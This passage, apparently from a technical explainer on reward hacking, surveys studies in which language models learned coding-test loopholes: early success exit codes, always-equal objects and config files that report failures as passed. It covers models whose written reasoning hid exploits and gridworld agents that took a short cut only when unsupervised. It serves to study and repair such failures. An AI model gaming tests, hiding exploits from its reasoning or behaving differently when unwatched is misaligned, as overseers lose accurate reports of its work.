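### Telling a language model about an exploit

Language models can learn about an exploit from text, so they don't need a recording. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this ability to study how models behave after learning to exploit their training tests. They either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents that mentioned them, such as articles and blog posts.

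Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. The programming tasks had three loopholes. A submission could end the test program early with an exit code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

Training on about 70,000 synthetic documents taught the models about the exploits. Asked general questions about reward hacking, they named these specific exploits 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent before. They still almost never used the exploits unprompted, but those rare uses were enough for both Olmo models to learn to exploit the tests under reinforcement learning, in both of their runs. Neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned them, at least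 under most of the training settings. The loopholes and the reward were the same, so a designer who had tried only the documents on GPT-OSS could have wrongly concluded that the reward was safe from exploitation.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents needed both knowledge and reward to exploit the tests. They used the same three loopholes and four other open models, all of which learned to exploit the tests after training on documents followed by reinforcement learning. For two of the models, they also tried each kind of training alone, and the agents rarely passed even the leaky tests.

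These experiments show that the exploits earn reward, but not that they earn more than solving the problems as intended. Hu and colleagues chose hard problems, and when the prompt described the exploits, the share of submissions that passed a strict version of the tests stayed near zero throughout. The exploits therefore only had to earn more reward than failed attempts, as in the example of the agent that seldom reaches the dock.

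EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports how hard it can be to get models to discover exploits. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and put clues in the problem descriptions so that a model could work out the exploits. It then trained Qwen 3 models with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Even the slow rise in measured exploits was partly an artefact, because some of the weak tests passed honest attempts that had bugs, and the measure counted these as exploits.

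EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5 per cent, so Qwen could find exploits but seldom used them unless asked. GPT-OSS learned readily from worked examples here, although documents had no effect on it in Golechha and colleagues' runs. The two projects differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but if one way of seeding fails, it is worth trying the other.

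### When a hint sounds like permission

One objection is that a model told to look for exploits may conclude that the designer wants them. If it then exploits the tests, it may be following instructions, and the result would be weak evidence about R. Worked examples and documents could have a similar effect, since a model may treat whatever it was trained on as acceptable.

The control run keeps the same hints but changes the reward so that the exploit is not rewarded. If the exploit becomes more common equally in both runs, the hints explain the increase, but if it does so only where it is rewarded, R explains it. Golechha and colleagues trained control models that differed only in that the exploits no longer worked, though they used them to study other kinds of misbehaviour. In an ablation, the detector should count attempts in the control run, because a disabled exploit can never succeed.

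Khalifa and colleagues' penalties are the nearest published equivalent. They rewarded the seeded Qwen2.5-7B with 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 for a cheat instead of 1, while an honest solution still earned 1. Cheating fell below 20 per cent at all three levels, and larger cuts reduced it more. The run that reached 96 per cent used the same starting model and examples, so the difference must come from the reward. A cheat that earns 0.75 is still rewarded more than a failed attempt, which may be why the smallest cut was the least effective.

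*Right in the Right Way* (2026) starts with a Qwen model fine-tuned on examples of the same puzzles, 10 per cent of which are cheats. When trained on the test result alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. A method that also learns a reward from the demonstrations produced very little cheating from the same starting point. But this method changes more than how much a cheat is rewarded, so the comparison isn't a clean control.

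The designer has to compare the two runs, not just watch the control. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, cheating also faded when the reward was random numbers, so the exploit could decline in the control run for reasons unrelated to whether it is rewarded.

Another check is to vary what the hint implies about the designer's wishes. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, from asking it to exploit the tests to telling it not to. The model learned the exploits under all six, and fastest when asked to. Hu and colleagues tried five versions on four models and found that a prohibition delayed and reduced the exploits without preventing them. Their synthetic documents even called the exploits misaligned, but models trained on those documents still learned to use the exploits. Permission affects the timing, but it can't fully explain the behaviour, because models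 also learn the exploits when told not to use them.

The model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it interpreted the designer's intent. In the runs with documents, Hu and colleagues found that the reasoning hid or disguised about 30 per cent of the exploits by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma.

Finally, the designer should remove the hints, keep training on R, and see whether the exploit becomes more or less common. Khalifa and colleagues told a model to use a loophole during training, then dropped that instruction for the test, and cheating nearly disappeared. The model had learned to cheat when told to. A similar drop wouldn't rule out R as the source of the exploit, because R would not yet have rewarded or discouraged the exploit without the hints.

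## Deciding whether the base reward was at fault

If an exploit comes back after the designer removes the shaping reward F, the base reward R may be at fault. But the intended behaviour may still earn more than the exploit under R, and the agent may have settled on the exploit only because it never found anything better. In that case, changing R would be the wrong fix.

*Q-Learning Lab* produces both situations in one small grid. With a reward of 5 for the pit, the agent ended up there in all ten seeds although the goal was worth more, so it needed more exploration. With a reward of 20, the agent again ended up in the pit in all ten seeds, but the pit was now the best choice, with a return of 16.86, so the reward was wrong. The tool's developer at first mistook the case with the smaller reward for reward hacking.

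### Walking into the water

The same confusion can arise with language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small test worlds into text. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in episodes of at most 50 steps. The model receives a grid of symbols and a list of four moves, but no description of the goal or the rewards. These worlds have no separate shaping term, so every run trains the model on R alone.

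In the Island Navigation world, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and stepping into the water ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They apparently misidentified it as the goal, and the algorithm reinforced the mistake. An attempt that ends in the water after 3 steps has a return of −3, while one that wanders until time runs out has a return of −50. If one attempt in a group of four ends in the water and the other three run out of time, the one that ends in the water gets an advantage of about +1.7.

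Reaching the goal returns about 45, so R favours it by a wide margin. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to go there in one run, but the result didn't hold across seeds. Four larger models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training averaged between 43 and 46. A designer who saw only the models that drowned might have rewritten R even though it was working.

### A tie in Boat Race

Boat Race, a simplified version of CoastRunners, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the original worlds. The track is a ring of eight cells with an arrow on every second one. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The agent is meant to go round clockwise, but it can step onto an arrow, step back off and repeat. A hidden reward, not used in training, adds 1 for each clockwise step and subtracts 1 for each step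 back.

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on stepping back and forth. Their observed reward levelled off at about 22 and their hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao describe completing laps as the globally optimal policy and report that the models never sampled it. They estimate the maximum observed reward at about 50, so the models look stuck at less than half of the observed reward they could earn, as in Island Navigation.

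The reward values don't support this reading. The map and the exact numbers are in the code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*. An agent sailing clockwise alternates between arrow cells, worth 3 − 1 = 2, and corner cells, worth −1. A lap of eight steps earns

4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4

or 0.5 per step. An agent that steps back and forth also gets 2 and −1 in turn, which is again 0.5 per step. The two sequences of rewards are identical from the first step, so the lap and the loop tie for every discount factor and every episode length. A comment in the code mentions that other solutions get the same reward as the correct one.

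No behaviour can earn more than one point every two steps, because no two arrow cells are adjacent, so the most an agent can get in 50 steps is 25. The estimate of 50 fits the original episodes, which lasted 100 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the larger models tested without further training, completed laps. It averaged 24.07 in observed reward and 48.42 out of a possible 50 in hidden reward. The trained models' loop earned about 2 points less observed reward, but both behaviours have the same maximum, so the gap must come from wasted moves.

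The lack of laps in the training data therefore doesn't explain why the loop persisted. Even if the model had sampled laps, R would not have rewarded them more than the loop. The loop is also easier to learn, because stepping back returns the agent to a cell where it has already learned the rewarding move, while sailing on requires it to learn a new move at the next corner.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies for what they saw as a failure to explore:

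- Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, still looped.
- An algorithm that compares actions taken from the same state, instead of whole episodes, changed nothing in the two worlds where they tested it.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore delayed the exploit in one world but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 didn't help there either.
- A small entropy bonus made no difference to the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models produce nonsense.

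Çağatan and Zhao report Boat Race results only for the larger models and the entropy bonus; their other tests cover different worlds. None of the remedies could have created an incentive to sail laps, because even crediting each step with exactly the reward it earned would show the two behaviours as equal.

Other kinds of agent end up in the loop too. The two standard algorithms in *AI Safety Gridworlds* both learned the loop over a million steps.

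A third world, Absent Supervisor, combines a failure to explore with a flaw in R. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. A short cut to the goal crosses a cell where R subtracts 30, but only if the supervisor is present. The designer wants the agent to take the long way every time, and the hidden reward subtracts the 30 whether or not the supervisor is there. R is therefore higher for the long way under supervision and for the short cut without it.

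Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were about 40 and 25. The gap at both sizes is 15, half of 30, so the models took the short cut in nearly every unsupervised episode. An agent that also took it under supervision couldn't average more than 50 − 15 = 35, so the larger model must often have gone the long way when the supervisor was present. It had learned roughly which behaviour R rewards most in each situation. More exploration could have helped the smaller model under supervision, but only a change to R would close the gap between observed and hidden reward.

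### What F contributed

When the exploit appears with F and disappears without it, the designer has to work out what F was doing. The dock-and-counter task illustrates three possibilities if we add a variant C. In C, the counter gives no base reward, and F gives 1.2 for each correct action instead of 0.5. In every variant, the dock is worth 8.57 and the agent trained on R + F prefers the counter route.

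| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter's return from R | 11.97 | 5.99 | 0 |
| Counter's return from F | 4.01 | 4.01 | 9.63 |
| Total | 15.99 | 10.00 | 9.63 |
| Delete F and retrain | Dock | Dock | Dock |
| Replace F with a potential-based version | Counter | Dock | Dock |
| Keep F but remove the counter's base reward | Dock | Dock | Counter route |

In variant C, only F rewards the exploit. In variant A, the exploit is already the better choice under R, and F only made it possible to find. In variant B, neither reward is enough alone, because 5.99 and 4.01 are each below 8.57, but their sum, 10.00, is above it.

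An ablation tests whether the exploit would have happened without F. In all three variants, it usually would not have. In B and C, the exploit is no longer worthwhile once F is removed. In A it still is, but the agent almost never reaches the counter without F to guide it. The ablation therefore can't show whether F made the exploit worthwhile or only guided the agent to it.

The other two tests in the table separate them. Replacing F with a potential-based version keeps the guidance but removes the incentive, so the exploit survives only in A. If the counter's base reward is removed and F is kept, the exploit survives only in C. If the agent chooses the dock in both tests, the exploit needed the incentive from both rewards.

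In variant B, removing either R or F sends the agent back to the dock, so the exploit needs both. R supplies 60 per cent of the exploit's return and F supplies 40 per cent, but these shares don't measure blame. How far each reward would have to change to remove the exploit is more useful to the designer. Under R alone, the counter returns about 2.6 less than the dock. F adds 4.01, so the exploit beats the dock only if F has more than about 64 per cent of its weight. With F at full weight, the exploit beats the dock only if the counter gives more than about 0.38 per step, and in variant B it gives 0.5.

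By the definition of an incentive, F is at fault in both B and C, because R ranks the dock first in each. But in B, R also gives a large reward for something the designer doesn't want. That reward could cause an exploit later even without shaping, because the counter can yield a higher return than the dock under R alone if γ is higher or if the agent often fails to reach the dock.

Real cases rarely fit one variant exactly. The circling bicycle in Klassen's example resembles variant C. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle is closer to variant A, but it also partly fits variant B if the shaping term rewarded some of the steps along the way.

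### Flaws that no learner reaches

Suppose R contains the counter from variant A, but no agent trained on R ever reaches it. People could reasonably disagree about whether R is at fault.

One position is that the specification is at fault wherever the flaw comes to light. The reward and the environment determine which behaviour scores best, and the learner only determines whether anyone notices. *AI Safety Gridworlds* takes this view of its own results, attributing the agents' poor hidden scores to the specification rather than to the agents or their settings. It also argues for fixing such flaws first, because an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it, whereas an agent that is merely bad at its task gets more reward by improving.

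The other position is that exploitation depends on training dynamics. Prime Intellect argues that advice to write better rewards is of little use to designers, because the same flawed reward can lead to fast, slow or no exploitation. It says an exploit takes hold if the model produces it at least occasionally, only some attempts in a batch contain it, and the intended task isn't already dominating the updates. Deng and colleagues add that closing every loophole gets harder as training environments grow more complex, so some will remain, and a team with a fixed budget needs to know whether an exploit will take over before the budget runs out.

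Prime Intellect presents its view as a complement to the specification view. It warns that rare exploits are "just slow", and it doesn't conclude that a flaw is tolerable if no learner reaches it.

Changing the training problems can suppress an exploit without removing the loophole. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, easier problems reduced reward hacking, which supports the dynamics view. But the problem orders Deng and colleagues chose only delayed their exploit's takeover, so it could still happen with longer training.

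Repeated training also raises the chance of a visit to the counter. In variant A, the chance is 0.95 per cent over 100,000 episodes for an ε-greedy agent that knows the dock. A team that trains 100 such agents, or one agent for 100 times as long, has about a 61 per cent chance of at least one visit.

A flaw that seems tolerable with one learner may not be tolerable with a stronger one. The two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge went unreported for years, until exploration improved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks, and associates reinforcement learning with substantially more reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues took three models trained on their number puzzles, tested them on a set of programming problems called HumanEval, and found that larger models and those specialised in coding were more prone to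 exploits. However, the three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison shows little about size. Absent Supervisor gives clearer evidence about size, because the larger model found better behaviour under supervision but kept taking the short cut whenever R favoured doing so.

The dynamics view helps predict when an exploit will appear. It can also justify postponing a repair, provided the learner, budget and environment stay the same and the agent stops learning once it is in use. But it is a poor reason to call R sound, because teams often extend runs, switch to larger models and add shaping terms. In the dock-and-counter task, adding F turned a flaw that agents hardly ever found into one they found routinely.

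### Faulty environments

The counter may also be broken. R might then be right to reward what the counter is supposed to record, and the fault would be in the environment. Comparing returns can't detect this, because a return depends on both the reward and what the environment lets the agent do.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. If the reward is flawed, the agent follows the environment's rules and scores well without doing what the designer wanted. If the environment is flawed, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or a missing constraint lets the agent skip the challenge. A flawed reward generally needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment generally needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint.

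Dharna and colleagues concede that the line between reward faults and environment faults is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment specify the task together. Their classification sometimes depends on the repair that researchers chose. In StarCraft, the game's own AI took over when the agents left the area they controlled, and the researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues therefore count it as a fault in the environment, but they would have counted it as a fault in the reward if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving. In CoastRunners, the score would probably have been a good enough reward on a track without the lagoon.

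The designer can ask whether the exploit would work where the agent will eventually operate. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. It learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game, so the imitation needed fixing rather than the reward. If the exploit would also work in the real setting, a more accurate simulator won't remove it, and the designer has to change the setting or the reward.

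### The repair for each case

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| R favours the intended behaviour, but the agent never found it | Keep R. Provide demonstrations, better exploration or potential-based shaping. |
| R rates the exploit and the intended behaviour equally | Change R so that the intended behaviour earns more. |
| Only F pays for the exploit | Remove F, correct it or make it potential-based. |
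| R prefers the exploit, and F made it findable | Change R. Deleting F only hides the problem. |
| R and F pay enough only together | Replace F first, then reduce what R gives for the exploit. |
| The exploit depends on a bug | Fix the environment, and check that the exploit doesn't also work in the real setting. |

Changing a reward that isn't at fault can replace one bad behaviour with another. In Island Navigation, a penalty of 50 for entering the water would lower the return for drowning after 3 steps from −3 to −53. Wandering for the whole episode would then score slightly better, at −50, so the models might well learn to wander instead, and they would still need help finding the goal.

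In Boat Race, the designer could subtract 3 whenever the agent leaves an arrow cell the way it came. Going back and forth once would then earn 2 − 4 = −2, while a lap would still earn 4. Making the arrow rewards potential-based would be a mistake, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* traces the problem to a reward that isn't potential-based. A lap and a back-and-forth move both end where they began, so without discounting the arrow rewards would cancel, and eight steps of either would earn −8.

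When only F rewards the exploit, a very small change can fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that got a bonus for every screen that looked new. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

If R is at fault, the designer has to check the repair under the reward the agent will train on. In variant A, the dock earns more than the counter under R alone once the counter gives less than about 0.72 per step, but with the original F included, the counter has to give less than 0.38. The original F is also worth keeping as a test, even if the final agent will train without it, because it leads agents to the place where R used to fail. If the designer turns F into a potential-based term and the agent still settles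 at the counter, the repair to R wasn't enough.

A repair can also make the intended task harder and so encourage the exploit it was meant to stop. When Prime Intellect forbade the letter "v" in an experiment that secretly rewarded the word "silver", the model used the word even more, apparently because the visible rules had become too hard to satisfy.

The repaired system needs the same tests as the original, since fixing one exploit often exposes another. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams of agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. At first the world had no edges, and the hiders grabbed a piece of wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the world and penalized agents for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the new walls, and the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get into the hiders' shelters.
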